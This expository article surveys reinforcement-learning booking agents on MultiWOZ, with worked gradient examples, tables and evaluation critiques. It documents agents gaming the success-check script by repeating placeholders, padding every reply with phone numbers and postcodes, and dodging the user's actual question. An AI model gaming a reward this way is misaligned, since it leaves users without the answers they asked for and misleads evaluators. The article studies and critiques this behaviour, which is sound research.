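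Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, though they have not tested this experimentally. Their measure of drift includes the final answers as well as the reasoning, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning must lower reward. The proof also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. In the translation game, the fluency reward improved both the English and the German.

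## A booking agent that lists train numbers

The negotiating agent practised with a partner that could refuse its demands. MultiWOZ had no such partner, so Zhao and colleagues trained a booking agent on recorded conversations, with the user's lines already fixed. Training the agent word by word raised its success rate from 60.96 to 79.07 per cent, close to the human clerks' 82.3, but its replies became strings of placeholders. A second agent, which chose latent actions instead of individual words, had almost the same success rate and replied in readable English.

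### A user who never reacts

A useless reply doesn't affect the rest of a recorded conversation. Suppose the tourist asks how long the journey takes and the model replies with gibberish. A real tourist would ask again or give up, but the recorded tourist goes on to ask for two tickets, as she did after the clerk's answer. The context for the model's next reply also contains the clerk's words instead of the gibberish.

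The model also gets no reward for asking a useful question. Asking the tourist when she wants to arrive would help it offer a suitable train in a live conversation, but in a recorded one she gives her arrival time whether or not the model asks. Zhao and colleagues compare this set-up to a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect the situations that follow.

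Because the user's lines are fixed, the reward depends only on which placeholders the replies contain and in which turns they appear. The model doesn't have to pick the right train, because the script looks up the trains that fit the dialogue state.

A user simulator that reacts to each reply removes some of these problems, but success can still rise while replies become less accurate. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a language model on task success with such a simulator. The model's success rate rose from 54.7 to 56.9 per cent, and the rate at which its replies left out or made up facts rose from 1.50 to 1.89 per cent.

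### The same success rate with and without English

Zhao and colleagues tested both agents before and after reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | – | – | 90% | 82.3% |
| Word by word, supervised | 3.98 | 18.9 | 71.33% | 60.96% |
| Word by word, after reinforcement | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5% | 79.07% |
| Latent actions, supervised | 4.05 | 19.1 | 67.98% | 57.36% |
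| Latent actions, after reinforcement | 5.22 | 12.8 | 82.78% | 79.2% |

In one printed example, the user has just given her departure day and latest arrival time. The word-by-word agent's reply begins like a sentence about a departing train and ends "on [train_id] [train_id] [value_count] [train_id] leaving". The placeholder for the train number occurs four times, including once at the start of the reply. The evaluation script requires it only once and does not penalise repeats. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to keep producing entities because this exploited the script.

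The version of the script in use at the time checked for a train number even if the user had not requested one, according to *LAVA* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2020). A conversation about trains could therefore give the user everything they asked for and still fail the check because it never mentioned a train number. Later versions, such as the one described earlier, do not have this requirement. When Lubis and colleagues rescored their best agent with a later version, its success rate rose from 83.38 to 94.80 per cent.

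A dialogue can pass the success check only if it also passes the inform check, so dividing the success rate by the inform rate gives the share of dialogues with a suitable offer in which the agent also produced every placeholder the script required. This share is 91 per cent for the human clerks. Reinforcement learning raised it from 85 to 98 per cent for the word-by-word agent and from 84 to 96 per cent for the latent-action agent. Both agents therefore surpassed the clerks on this measure, although one of them could no longer write a sentence.

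The two trained agents' success rates differ by 0.13 percentage points, or about one conversation in the test set of 1,000. Only perplexity, BLEU and the replies themselves show how different the agents are.

Word-by-word training doesn't always lower BLEU this much. In a comparison by Lubis and colleagues, the success rate of an ordinary network without latent actions rose from 52.25 to 75.18 per cent, while its BLEU fell only from 20 to 15. The collapse to 1.4 therefore probably depended on the training settings as well as on the use of words as actions. Zhao and colleagues, for example, gave their agent no supervised updates during reinforcement learning.

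### Why training pushes down the direct answer

The same reward can also favour a fluent reply with the wrong fact in it. In the following constructed example, the tourist asks when her train arrives. The check looks only for the train number, no other reply in the conversation contains it, and everything else is in order. This one turn therefore decides whether the dialogue passes. The policy chooses among three replies:

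| Reply | Probability | Reward | Change in score, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: train number only | 0.3 | 1 | +0.15 |
| B: arrival time only | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C: both | 0.2 | 1 | +0.10 |

The policy holds a score sᵢ for each reply and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, πᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). Its average reward is J = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The derivative of J with respect to one score is

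∂J/∂sᵢ = πᵢ · (rᵢ − J),

where rᵢ is the reward for that reply. For A this gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. The same calculation gives −0.25 for B and +0.10 for C.

Training lowers the score of B, the direct answer, even though it is exactly what the tourist asked for. A and C both earn the full reward, but A gains more because the formula multiplies the advantage by the current probability, which starts at 0.3 for A and 0.2 for C. If the starting probabilities were swapped, C would gain more. The success reward is the same for a reply that ignores the question and one that answers it and adds the train number.

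The early lead grows if training continues in small steps. By the time B has fallen to 5 per cent, A is at about 70 per cent and C at about 25. The policy's chance of passing has then risen from 50 to 95 per cent, while the tourist's chance of learning her arrival time has fallen from 70 to 30 per cent.

The scores don't change if the train number also appears in another reply, because all three replies then earn 1 and every rᵢ − J is zero. Only conversations that would otherwise fail put pressure on the direct answer. A real word-by-word agent also spreads the update over individual words and estimates it from samples, so chance can decide whether A or C ends up with the higher score.

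### Mixing in human replies

Researchers commonly alternate reinforcement learning with imitation to keep an agent's language intact, as Lewis and colleagues did for the negotiating agent. On MultiWOZ, Zhao and colleagues tried one supervised update for every 100 policy-gradient updates, which improved perplexity and BLEU. In the conversation where the first agent listed train numbers, the agent trained this way replied that the train leaves at a certain time and offered to book a ticket. However, the supervised updates also limited the reward the agent could reach.

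The constructed example shows where such a limit can come from. Suppose the human clerk gave only the arrival time, so that every supervised update makes B more likely. Let λ be the number of supervised updates per policy-gradient update, with equal step sizes. The supervised update pushes B's score up in proportion to λ(1 − π), where π is the current probability of B. The policy gradient pushes it down in proportion to π(1 − π). The total is

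(1 − π)(λ − π),

which is negative while π is above λ and positive while it is below. B therefore settles at a probability of λ, and the dialogue passes with probability 1 − λ. At 100 to 1, the direct answer ends up at 1 per cent. At 4 to 1, the ratio in the negotiation experiments, it ends up at 25 per cent, and the pass rate stops at 75. In this example, every point of probability that the direct answer keeps costs a point of success.

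Grammar is easier to preserve than the direct answer. A well-formed sentence containing a train number passes the check just as well as an ungrammatical string of train numbers, so a weak training pressure towards human sentences can be enough to keep the responses grammatical. The same pressure is much less able to preserve the direct answer, because the reward favours other responses over it.

More imitation during training can limit how much the reward improves. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) describes an agent that received one supervised update for each reinforcement update and practised on a fixed user simulator. Its language did not deteriorate, with BLEU rising from 18.14 to 19.89, but its success rate on MultiWOZ fell from 71.50 to 70.70 per cent and its inform rate from 84.90 to 82.30.

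### Choosing what to say while the wording stays fixed

The latent-action agent avoids this conflict by leaving the wording out of reinforcement learning. It consists of two networks. An encoder reads the context c and chooses a code z, and a decoder turns the code into a reply x:

p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(x | z),

where the sum runs over all codes. In the version that worked best on MultiWOZ, a code consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, different codes. Nobody assigns meanings to the symbols. The networks work them out during supervised training, from the human replies alone. As the decoder writes, it can give more weight to some symbols for one word and to others for the next. This helps with long replies that do several things, such as offering a train and asking about tickets.

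Supervised training maximises

E[ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( p(z | c) ‖ p(z) ),

where x is the human reply and the average is over codes that the encoder draws. The first term favours codes from which the decoder can reproduce the human reply. The second is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the encoder's distribution over codes moves away from a reference distribution p(z), here one in which all codes are equally likely. Zhao and colleagues set its weight β to 0.01. Without it, the encoder became so certain of its codes that reinforcement learning had few alternatives to explore. In the negotiation game, removing the penalty cut the best reward from 7.27 to 4.23.

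The agent's success rate also depends on which network draws the codes during training. A more standard objective draws them from a helper network that is given the human reply. The decoder is then never trained on codes that the encoder draws from the context alone, although these are the only codes it will receive in use. Three agents trained on MultiWOZ in this way had success rates between 23.0 and 45.8 per cent before any reinforcement learning, compared with 57.36 per cent for the agent described here.

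In the reinforcement stage, the policy gradient treats the code as the action:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log p(zₜ | cₜ) ].

Here Rₜ is the discounted reward at turn t. The agent makes one choice per turn instead of one per word, so a conversation with seven clerk turns of 15 words each has 7 choices to credit or blame instead of 105. The updates change only the encoder, so Zhao and colleagues did not mix in supervised updates for this agent.

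Success rose from 57.36 to 79.2 per cent, while perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22. The agent offered a train to the user who wanted to arrive by a certain time, gave its departure and arrival times, and asked whether to book it. Lubis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published code and found much the same pattern, with success rising from 57.26 to 78.18 per cent and BLEU falling from 18 to 12.

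The agent still lost about a third of its BLEU score. The decoder had not changed, so the loss must have come from the encoder, which now chose codes that produced replies less like the clerks'. Freezing the decoder preserves how the agent turns a code into words, but it does not limit which codes the agent chooses. Reinforcement learning can still move the agent from codes that answer the question to codes that list a phone number. It can also lead the agent to choose codes that were rare in supervised training, which the decoder turns into poor sentences, as happened with a later booking agent.

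### Reading reward against perplexity

A single pair of scores depends on when training stopped. An agent may have passed through a stage with a good success rate and sound English before its language collapsed. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed the language-constrained reward curve. At each checkpoint i during training, they recorded the model's perplexity pᵢ on the test set and its average reward Rᵢ in the test conversations. The curve is

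y(x) = max Rᵢ over all checkpoints i with pᵢ < x.

y(x) is the highest reward among checkpoints with perplexity below x. A larger x includes more checkpoints, so the curve never falls. The best agents' curves rise steeply at low perplexity.

With a perplexity limit of 6, for example, the latent-action agent's curve is at least 79.2 per cent, because the model with that success rate has a perplexity of 5.22. The word-by-word model that reached 79.07 per cent is included only when the limit is above 17.11. Between its two published scores, the word-by-word curve rises only as perplexity increases. The agent with one supervised update in a hundred has lower perplexity, but its curve ends at a lower reward.

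The curve also helps a developer decide when to stop training. They can set a limit on perplexity and take the best checkpoint below it. They should compute the curve for this on validation data, because picking the best of many checkpoints on the test set makes every agent look slightly better than it is.

However, the reward on the vertical axis has the same gaps as the success check, and a few evasive answers barely change the perplexity on the horizontal axis. An agent that passes the check with fluent replies to the wrong questions can therefore still appear in the top left corner.

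### A star rating answered with a phone number

The exchange about the arrival time was made up, but *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* prints a similar one. The agent is the best from *LAVA*, which used latent actions and the success reward. A user looking for a hotel asks whether it has a certain star rating. The human clerk had answered no and said how many stars the available places have. The agent replies that the hotel is a guesthouse and gives its area, phone number and postcode, but doesn't mention stars.

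The user then asks for something in a particular price range. The agent replies with the hotel's address, postcode and phone number. This is its third reply in a row to include the phone number and postcode, which the user never asked for. The script's list of five slots includes both of these, but not the star rating or price range. The dialogue receives the full success score of 1.0.

The paper attributes such mismatches to the way the test joins recorded user lines to generated replies. This explains some of the oddities in the conversation. For example, the agent books a room where the human clerk had only suggested a hotel, so the recorded user's next line asks for a reservation that the agent has already made. But it doesn't explain the reply about the star rating, because the user's question came immediately before that reply and the agent received the original context, including the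 clerk's own words. The human clerk answered the question from the same context.

The reward gave the agent no reason to do the same. Including the star rating would have earned nothing extra, while the phone number and postcode would have counted if the user's goal had requested them, so always giving both prepared the agent for every such goal. The printed conversation is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent did this. It also doesn't include the supervised model's reply to the same question, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the evasion or left it in place.

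## A booking agent that repeats placeholders

Zhao and colleagues kept their booking agent's English readable by letting it choose latent actions while the decoder stayed fixed. *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* (Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas, 2022) used the same design, but its agent still learned to fill its replies with repeated placeholders. With the success reward alone, the agent matched the best published success rates on MultiWOZ at a BLEU of almost zero. Two restraints on training made the sentences readable again, but the agent still didn't always answer the user. In one printed example, it writes good English but doesn't give the reference number the user asked for.

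### What LAVA gained and lost

LAVA, the agent that answered a question about stars with a reply about a phone number, was the strongest latent-action agent at the time. Lubis and colleagues built it because they suspected that the codes in Zhao and colleagues' agent represented the state of the conversation more than the reply to give. They first trained a network to compress human replies into codes and reconstruct the replies from them. In LAVA's best version, supervised training then penalised the agent for choosing codes far from the code of the human reply. The reinforcement stage used only the success reward.

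LAVA's success rate rose from 57.96 to 83.38 per cent in that stage, and its BLEU fell from 18 to 12. When Lubis and colleagues retrained Zhao and colleagues' agent, it lost just as much BLEU, and its success rate ended five points below LAVA's. The better codes therefore raised the reward but did not reduce the loss of BLEU. A version of LAVA with continuous codes (lists of ordinary numbers instead of symbols from a fixed set) reached a success rate of only 64.96 per cent, and its BLEU fell from 19 to 9.

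Under the later evaluation script, LAVA passes the success check 94.80 per cent of the time, more often than the human clerks, but it did much less well with people. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 400 conversations with paid users, of whom 63.25 per cent said that LAVA had met their goal. 90.75 per cent said the same of AuGPT, a system built on the language model GPT-2, although AuGPT passes the check in only 67.2 per cent of recorded conversations.

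LAVA's drop may have causes other than the success reward. The recorded test supplies the correct dialogue state at every turn, but with live users LAVA relied on a separate program that gets the whole state right only about half the time. AuGPT also learned from far more text than LAVA did.

### Two requests and two long replies

Vlastelica and colleagues call their agent TCUP. It uses a continuous code of 200 numbers for each reply. During supervised training, a coin flip decided whether the decoder received a code based on the context alone or one based on the human reply as well. The context-only codes trained the decoder on the kind of code it would receive in use. Supervised training also put extra weight on getting the placeholders right.

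In one conversation with the unrestrained agent, the user gives the details of a hotel stay and asks for the reference number. The agent repeats the placeholder for the hotel's name several times, mixed with the one for the reference number. It then produces a run of phone numbers, followed by a long string of hotel names separated by "-ly". The "-ly" comes from phrases such as "cheaply priced", which appear in the prepared corpus as a price placeholder followed by an ending.

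In the other conversation, the user writes "just the address please". The agent gives an attraction's name, address, postcode and phone number, then repeats the list until the reply breaks off in the fourth round.

Both dialogues passed the success check. Both replies also contain what the user asked for, unlike LAVA's reply about the stars. A patient user could find the reference number among the hotel names. This agent's shortcut is to produce so many placeholders that the required one is very likely among them.

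### Why long replies and unfamiliar codes pass

The success check looks for a placeholder anywhere in a reply and subtracts nothing for the rest. Vlastelica and colleagues point out that long replies therefore pass more easily, even if they are incoherent. As a rough model, suppose each placeholder has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that the check requires. A reply with n placeholders then contains it with probability

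1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 41 per cent for five placeholders and 96 per cent for thirty.

Length doesn't explain why the sentences become incoherent. The fixed decoder learned to write from the codes used in supervised training, so its output for a very different code can be almost anything, including a loop. Vlastelica and colleagues compare the decoder to a flawed game simulator, in which a policy can find high-scoring states that have little to do with playing the game well. They report that their unrestrained policy learned to choose codes that would be very rare under the distribution used in supervised training. Plots of the codes fit this account, showing clear groups by domain after supervised training and less distinct groups after unrestrained reinforcement learning.

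Continuous codes make such outliers easier to reach because each number can grow without limit. Some newer systems use a fixed list of codes instead. In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that converse about images. For each word, the policy picks one of 128 codes and a frozen network turns it into text. In ratings by a language model, this method did about 4 per cent better on average than reinforcement learning on the words themselves. A fixed list prevents the policy from choosing a code that the decoder has never seen, but the policy can still put familiar codes in an unfamiliar order.

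### A penalty for unusual codes

One of the two restraints on TCUP is a KL penalty in the reward:

r(x, c) = succ(x) − β · KL( π(z | c) ‖ p(z) ).

Here succ(x) is 1 if the reply x contains the correct requested slots and 0 otherwise, and π(z | c) is the policy's distribution over codes in context c. The reference distribution p(z) is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each of the 200 numbers. Supervised training had already pulled the codes towards p(z), so the decoder can handle codes that are likely under it. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for leaving that region.

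For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL term is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

When σ is 1, the term is 0 for a mean of 0, 0.5 for a mean of 1 and 4.5 for a mean of 3. If β were 0.01, moving ten of the 200 numbers to a mean of 3 would add a penalty of 0.45, nearly half the reward for a successful reply.

The reference p(z) is the same in every context. If the codes for "the phone number is" and "the reference number is" are equally common, the penalty treats them alike, whatever the user has just asked. It keeps the policy to codes that produce readable sentences, but it doesn't favour the sentence that answers the question.

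Measuring the penalty against the supervised model's choices in the same context would protect answers better. The policy with the highest penalised reward then gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀ · exp(r / β),

where π₀ is the reply's probability under the supervised model and r is its success reward. In the constructed example of the tourist who asks when her train arrives, a β of 0.5 moves the probability of giving only the train number from 0.3 to 0.53, only the arrival time from 0.5 to 0.12, and both from 0.2 to 0.35. The tourist's chance of learning the arrival time falls from 70 to 47 per cent, whereas training without a penalty had cut it to 30 per cent and was still lowering it.

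A strong penalty can also prevent useful changes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that constraining the probability of individual words curbs reward exploitation in language models, but restricts the policy so much that it performs worse. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead constrains the direction of the training updates, and reports that this substantially delays the exploitation.

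### Replaying replies that passed

Vlastelica and colleagues also stored the agent's replies from successful dialogues so that it could learn from them repeatedly. During training, they swapped each new reply in a batch for a stored one with probability λ. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary policy gradient, and at λ = 1 the agent learns only from stored replies. They left out replies from failed dialogues because the success check covers the whole dialogue, so a good early reply would count as a failure if a later one went wrong.

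Replay keeps the agent close to the supervised model, probably because many stored replies date from early in training, when the agent still wrote like that model. Learning from a stored reply with a reward of 1 makes that reply more likely, much as a supervised update would. Unlike the supervised updates that Zhao and colleagues mixed in, replay doesn't work against the reward, because the agent imitates only replies that earned a reward.

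For the same reason, replay can't protect an answer that the check doesn't test for. In the arrival-time example, a dialogue fails if the tourist gets only the direct answer, so that answer never enters the store. A reply with only the train number does enter it, and so can an evasive reply if the rest of its dialogue satisfies the check.

### The trade-off between success and BLEU

Vlastelica and colleagues compared the restraints by training TCUP with and without each one, averaging three runs per version. Supervised training alone gave the highest BLEU but a low success rate. Reinforcement learning raised success and lowered BLEU. Each restraint reduced the loss of BLEU, with replay reducing it more than the KL penalty did, and using both brought further gains. Without replay, results also varied more between runs.

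Even with replay, BLEU kept falling roughly linearly during training. Replay only slows the decline, so the final BLEU still depends on when training stops. Too much replay keeps the agent close to its early experience and limits its ability to find better replies.

The comparison with other systems includes MarCo, which learned only by supervised training, and HDNO, another agent trained with reinforcement learning:

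| Agent | Success | Inform | BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarCo | 87.2% | 94.5% | 17.3 | 3,002 | 16.0 |
| HDNO | 83.4% | 93.3% | 17.8 | 315 | 15.0 |
| LAVA, discrete codes | 93.5% | 95.9% | 10.8 | 708 | 13.3 |
| TCUP, continuous codes | 95.9% | 96.3% | 10.3 | 1,838 | 15.1 |
| TCUP, discrete codes | 92.1% | 96.1% | 14.3 | 1,490 | 14.3 |

Continuous TCUP produced every required placeholder in 99.6 per cent of the dialogues where it made a suitable offer, compared with 92 per cent for MarCo (success divided by inform). TCUP's replies are slightly shorter than MarCo's on average, so the restrained agent's success no longer depends on long replies.

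Runs with different restraint strengths ranged from high BLEU with lower success to high success with lower BLEU. Vlastelica and colleagues describe these runs as a Pareto front, a set of results in which none is better than another on both measures. The two versions of TCUP in the table meet this definition, because one has the higher success rate and the other the higher BLEU. An agent with 82 per cent success and a BLEU of 14 would not belong on a front with them, because discrete TCUP is better on both. The published curve is a polynomial fitted to the runs, so it shows their general trend, not the best achievable trade-off.

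### Why not add BLEU to the reward?

Developers could also reward BLEU directly, as some later agents do. Vlastelica and colleagues object that reliable measures of coherence are hard to build, and that someone has to decide how many points of BLEU are worth a point of success.

MultiWOZ researchers often rank systems by a combined score, which is BLEU plus the average of the inform and success rates. *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still uses it as a measure of overall quality. Discrete TCUP leads the table with 108.4, just ahead of MarCo with 108.2, but MarCo would lead if BLEU counted double, and continuous TCUP would lead if it counted a quarter as much. The behaviour of an agent trained on such a sum would also depend on the weight given to BLEU, and nothing in the data determines the right weight.

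*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. If BLEU is added, the policy could exploit it by using clerks' stock phrases, such as an offer of further help at the end of every reply.

### Can BLEU measure responsiveness?

BLEU did detect the collapse of the unrestrained agent, but it can rank a fluent reply to the wrong question above a correct answer. Suppose a user asks for an address and the human clerk wrote "the address is [attraction_address] . anything else ?". Two possible replies score as follows, with each placeholder and punctuation mark counted as a word:

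| Reply | Answers the question | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "the postcode is [attraction_postcode] . anything else ?" | No | 38 |
| "you can find it at [attraction_address]" | Yes | 0 |

The wrong answer shares six of its eight words with the clerk's reply, including the four-word ending. The right answer shares only the placeholder, so it has no matching pair of words and its BLEU is zero. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such extremes partly average out, but the score still gives no special weight to the word that answers the question.

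BLEU also does not always reveal a narrow vocabulary. HDNO has a slightly higher BLEU than MarCo, yet it used about a tenth as many distinct three-word sequences and only 103 different words in the whole test. Judging by variety alone can also be misleading, since some versions of TCUP with a KL penalty and no replay produced the greatest variety of word sequences without a correspondingly high BLEU.

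There is little evidence that BLEU tracks human judgement. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found a very weak correlation, if any, for replies on Twitter and in a technical help forum. Booking replies are more uniform, so BLEU might do better on them. For the trial where people used LAVA and AuGPT, *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of users who reached their goal had a correlation of 0.343 with BLEU and −0.460 with the success rate on recorded conversations. The trial included only four systems, far too few for a firm estimate. The BLEU figure is also doubtful because the rounded scores in the same paper give a correlation close to zero.

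TCUP's replies show that a restraint can improve an agent's language without ensuring that it answers the question. The published version of the paper prints the restrained agent's replies in the two gamed conversations. When the user wanted a reference number, the agent gave the hotel's address and phone number and asked whether it could help with anything else. It left out the reference number, which the unrestrained agent's unreadable reply had included. When the user wanted just the address, the restrained agent gave the address and repeated the phone number twice.

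Some of the placeholder repetition also remained after training with replay. In one longer conversation, the user asks about a type of restaurant, and the agent replies with a long list that repeats a single placeholder for a restaurant's name. When the user then asks for a table, the agent announces a booking for a certain day and time, though the user hasn't given either yet.

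## Re-scoring the leading booking agents

By 2021, several booking agents trained on the success reward passed the MultiWOZ check about as often as the human clerks, and LAVA passed it more often. LAVA's score stayed high when researchers changed the scoring script, but fell when they changed the conversation partner. In conversations with people, LAVA did much worse than AuGPT, which had trained only by imitation. Zhao and colleagues' latent-action agent did no better with people than DAMD, another agent trained by imitation.

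### Answers to someone else's question

In the recorded test, the user's lines answer the human clerk, not the agent. Nekvinda and Dušek's *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* gives an example with UBAR, an agent built on GPT-2. The user wants cheap Chinese food. The clerk had suggested a restaurant in the centre and offered to book it, but UBAR asks which area the user prefers. The recorded user replies, "Yes, go ahead and book it". UBAR then announces a booking, and the user says that no booking is needed, because the clerk had next asked for a day and time.

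The dialogue passes the check. The dialogue state contains the constraint "centre", which came from the clerk's suggestion and which neither UBAR nor the user mentioned. An agent can therefore benefit from the clerk's work.

The same mismatch can also make an agent fail. If it asks a sensible question at the turn where the clerk made an offer, the recorded user moves on as if the offer had been made, and the agent may have no other suitable turn to name a restaurant. The safest policy for this test is therefore to name a venue in as many replies as possible.

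In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) measured coherence, or how well the turns fit together, using a classifier trained to distinguish real neighbouring turns from random pairings. Three agents scored about 83 out of 100 on recorded conversations, and 96 to 97 when they talked to a simulator that reacted to them.

### One agent, several success rates

Scripts also differ in what they count as a suitable offer. Suppose the dialogue state is missing one constraint, so the database returns four restaurants, three of which fit the user's goal. Some scripts pick one of the four at random, so the offer passes 75% of the time. Others require only one of the four to fit, so the offer always passes. Stricter scripts require all four to fit, so the offer always fails.

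Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored 13 agents with one strict script. They also computed a lenient score, which accepts any overlap, ignores the other constraints once the state contains a name or ID, and takes the current domain from the human annotations. Seven of the agents had these success rates:

| Agent | Published | Strict script | Lenient script |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 94.8% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
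| HDNO | 83.0% | 83.4% | 90.2% |
| UBAR | 81.8% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| MarCo | 77.8% | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| UniConv | 76.3% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| SFN | 72.1% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| DAMD | 60.4% | 47.6% | 63.0% |

Under the strict script, UBAR fell from third place to seventh among the 13 agents, UniConv fell from fifth to eleventh, and SFN rose from tenth to fourth. UBAR's published score was too high because its evaluation had used some of the correct annotations. The ranking still isn't entirely fair, because six agents, including LAVA, received the correct dialogue state and the others had to predict it.

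The clerks' own replies passed 82.3 per cent of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test. They pass 90.9 per cent of the time with the strict script and 96.6 per cent with the lenient one, so LAVA is ahead of the clerks on one script and slightly behind them on the other.

BLEU scores also depend on how the data is prepared, because research groups replace database values with placeholders in different ways. Only 17.5 per cent of the replies with placeholders were identical in all the versions that Nekvinda and Dušek compared. With one version as the reference, the agent MinTL scores 19.4 and MarCo 17.3, but with another, MinTL scores 18.6 and MarCo 19.0.

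LAVA's success rate is stable across these scripts, but they all search for the same kinds of placeholder, so its replies are more informative. One user asks about the botanic gardens, and another wants an expensive restaurant in the centre with any type of food. LAVA gives both practically the same sentence, containing a name, address, postcode and phone number. None of the other 12 agents gives the second user a postcode or phone number. Two of them, HDNO and SFN, were also trained with reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't always produce this behaviour. However, LAVA, HDNO and SFN have the three smallest vocabularies of the 13 agents, with between 103 and 188 different words each, compared with 1,407 for the clerks.

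### A rule that always adds the phone number

In *DORA*, Jeon and Lee (2021) raised the success rate with a hand-written rule that does not depend on the user's question. Their agent's policy writes out explicit actions, such as "Hotel-Inform-Area", and a separate generator turns them into a sentence. Reinforcement learning on the success reward updates only the policy, and it raised success from 74.6 to 90.0 per cent while lowering BLEU from 15.35 to 12.61.

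People can read the policy's actions, so they can also edit them with a rule. Whenever the policy is about to give any information about a hotel, restaurant or attraction, the rule adds the phone number, address and postcode. If a user asks which part of town a hotel is in, the agent also gives all three. Apart from the reference number, these are the slots that the success check looks for in those domains.

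When Jeon and Lee applied the rule only at test time, success rose from 90.0 to 91.9 per cent and BLEU barely changed. A dialogue must pass the inform check to count as a success, and the agent's inform rate was 94.9 per cent, so the rule gained 1.9 of a possible 4.9 points. On a corrected version of the data, success rose from 90.4 to 91.6 per cent. For another version of the agent, which had also earned a reward for matching the clerks' actions, the rule added nothing to a success rate of 92.0 per cent. Jeon and Lee conclude that the extra reward and the rule had similar effects.

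Jeon and Lee's rule shows that an agent can pass more often by giving the same three facts every time. LAVA may have learned much the same habit from the success reward, but a developer can read the rule and remove it.

### From recorded users to live ones

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020), Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues assembled 16 complete systems and tested each on 1,000 goals in conversation with a rule-based user simulator. A conversation failed if it took more than 20 turns. They then hired 100 crowd workers to talk to each of five systems and judge whether it had completed the task.

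One of the policies was Zhao and colleagues' latent-action agent after reinforcement learning. The workers tested five systems, two of which used this policy. One combined it with a language-understanding component and hand-written rules for updating the dialogue state, and the other with a learned state tracker called SUMBT. The recorded test supplies the correct state, so the choice of tracker doesn't affect the results of that test.

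| System | Recorded | Simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written policy, rule-based state | – | 80.9% | 62% |
| Latent actions, rule-based state | 79.2% | 47.7% | 23% |
| Latent actions, SUMBT | 79.2% | 40.4% | 14% |
| DAMD, trained by imitation | 60.4% | 48.5% | 23% |
| Hand-written policy, SUMBT | – | 27.8% | 27% |

The latent-action agent was almost 19 points ahead of DAMD on recorded conversations, but had no lead with the simulator or with people. The hand-written policy with SUMBT ranked last with the simulator and second with people, although 100 conversations are too few to reliably distinguish 27 per cent from 23.

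Errors in the dialogue state explain some of the latent-action agent's fall, but not the gap between it and the system in the top row. The two systems use the same understanding component and state rules, and differ only in how they choose and word a reply. Yet the top system succeeded with 62 per cent of people and the latent-action agent with 23 per cent. The workers also rated the replies' appropriateness on a five-point scale. The top system scored 3.69, and the two latent-action systems scored 2.41 and 2.49, the lowest of the five.

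The latent-action agent did especially badly on complex tasks. It succeeded in 97 of 100 simulated conversations about trains alone, but in none of 100 that covered three domains. The top system succeeded in 69 of those 100.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning made the agent worse, because Takanobu and colleagues did not test the supervised version. Two other policies trained by imitation succeeded less often in the same pipeline, at 34.3 and 19.2 per cent in simulation. Some of what the agent learned from the success reward probably helped it with a live partner.

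The simulator's records also show how much unnecessary information the agent gave. Recall is the share of requested facts that the agent provided, and precision is the share of provided facts that the user had requested. The latent-action agent had a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.40, compared with 0.91 and 0.79 for the top system. HDSA, one of the imitation policies, had a similar imbalance (0.62 and 0.47), so the reward can't be the only cause.

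A conversation succeeds in this test if recall is perfect and the offer fits the goal, regardless of precision. Live testing therefore removes the mismatched turns but still doesn't penalise unnecessary facts. Newer tests can have the same gap. The 2025 paper *Universal Post-Processing Networks for Joint Optimization of Modules in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* reports precision separately but defines success by recall, a matching offer and a correct booking.

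### Training the simulator as well

Cheng and colleagues found that success rose when agents talked to a simulator, a language model trained on the user turns in MultiWOZ. The simulator receives a goal, crosses off each part as the conversation deals with it, and writes its next line from what remains. Takanobu and colleagues found that success fell, but their simulator followed hand-written rules and their agents were older. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

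The sentence score in the results below is the logarithm of a reply's perplexity under a separate language model, so a lower score means more predictable text. The last row shows the score for the human conversations in the test set.

| Agent | Recorded success | Simulator success | Sentence score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% | 0.80 | 97.0 |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% | 0.83 | 95.9 |
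| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| MTTOD, after reinforcement | – | 97.1% | 0.87 | 93.8 |
| Human conversations | – | – | 1.44 | 93.1 |

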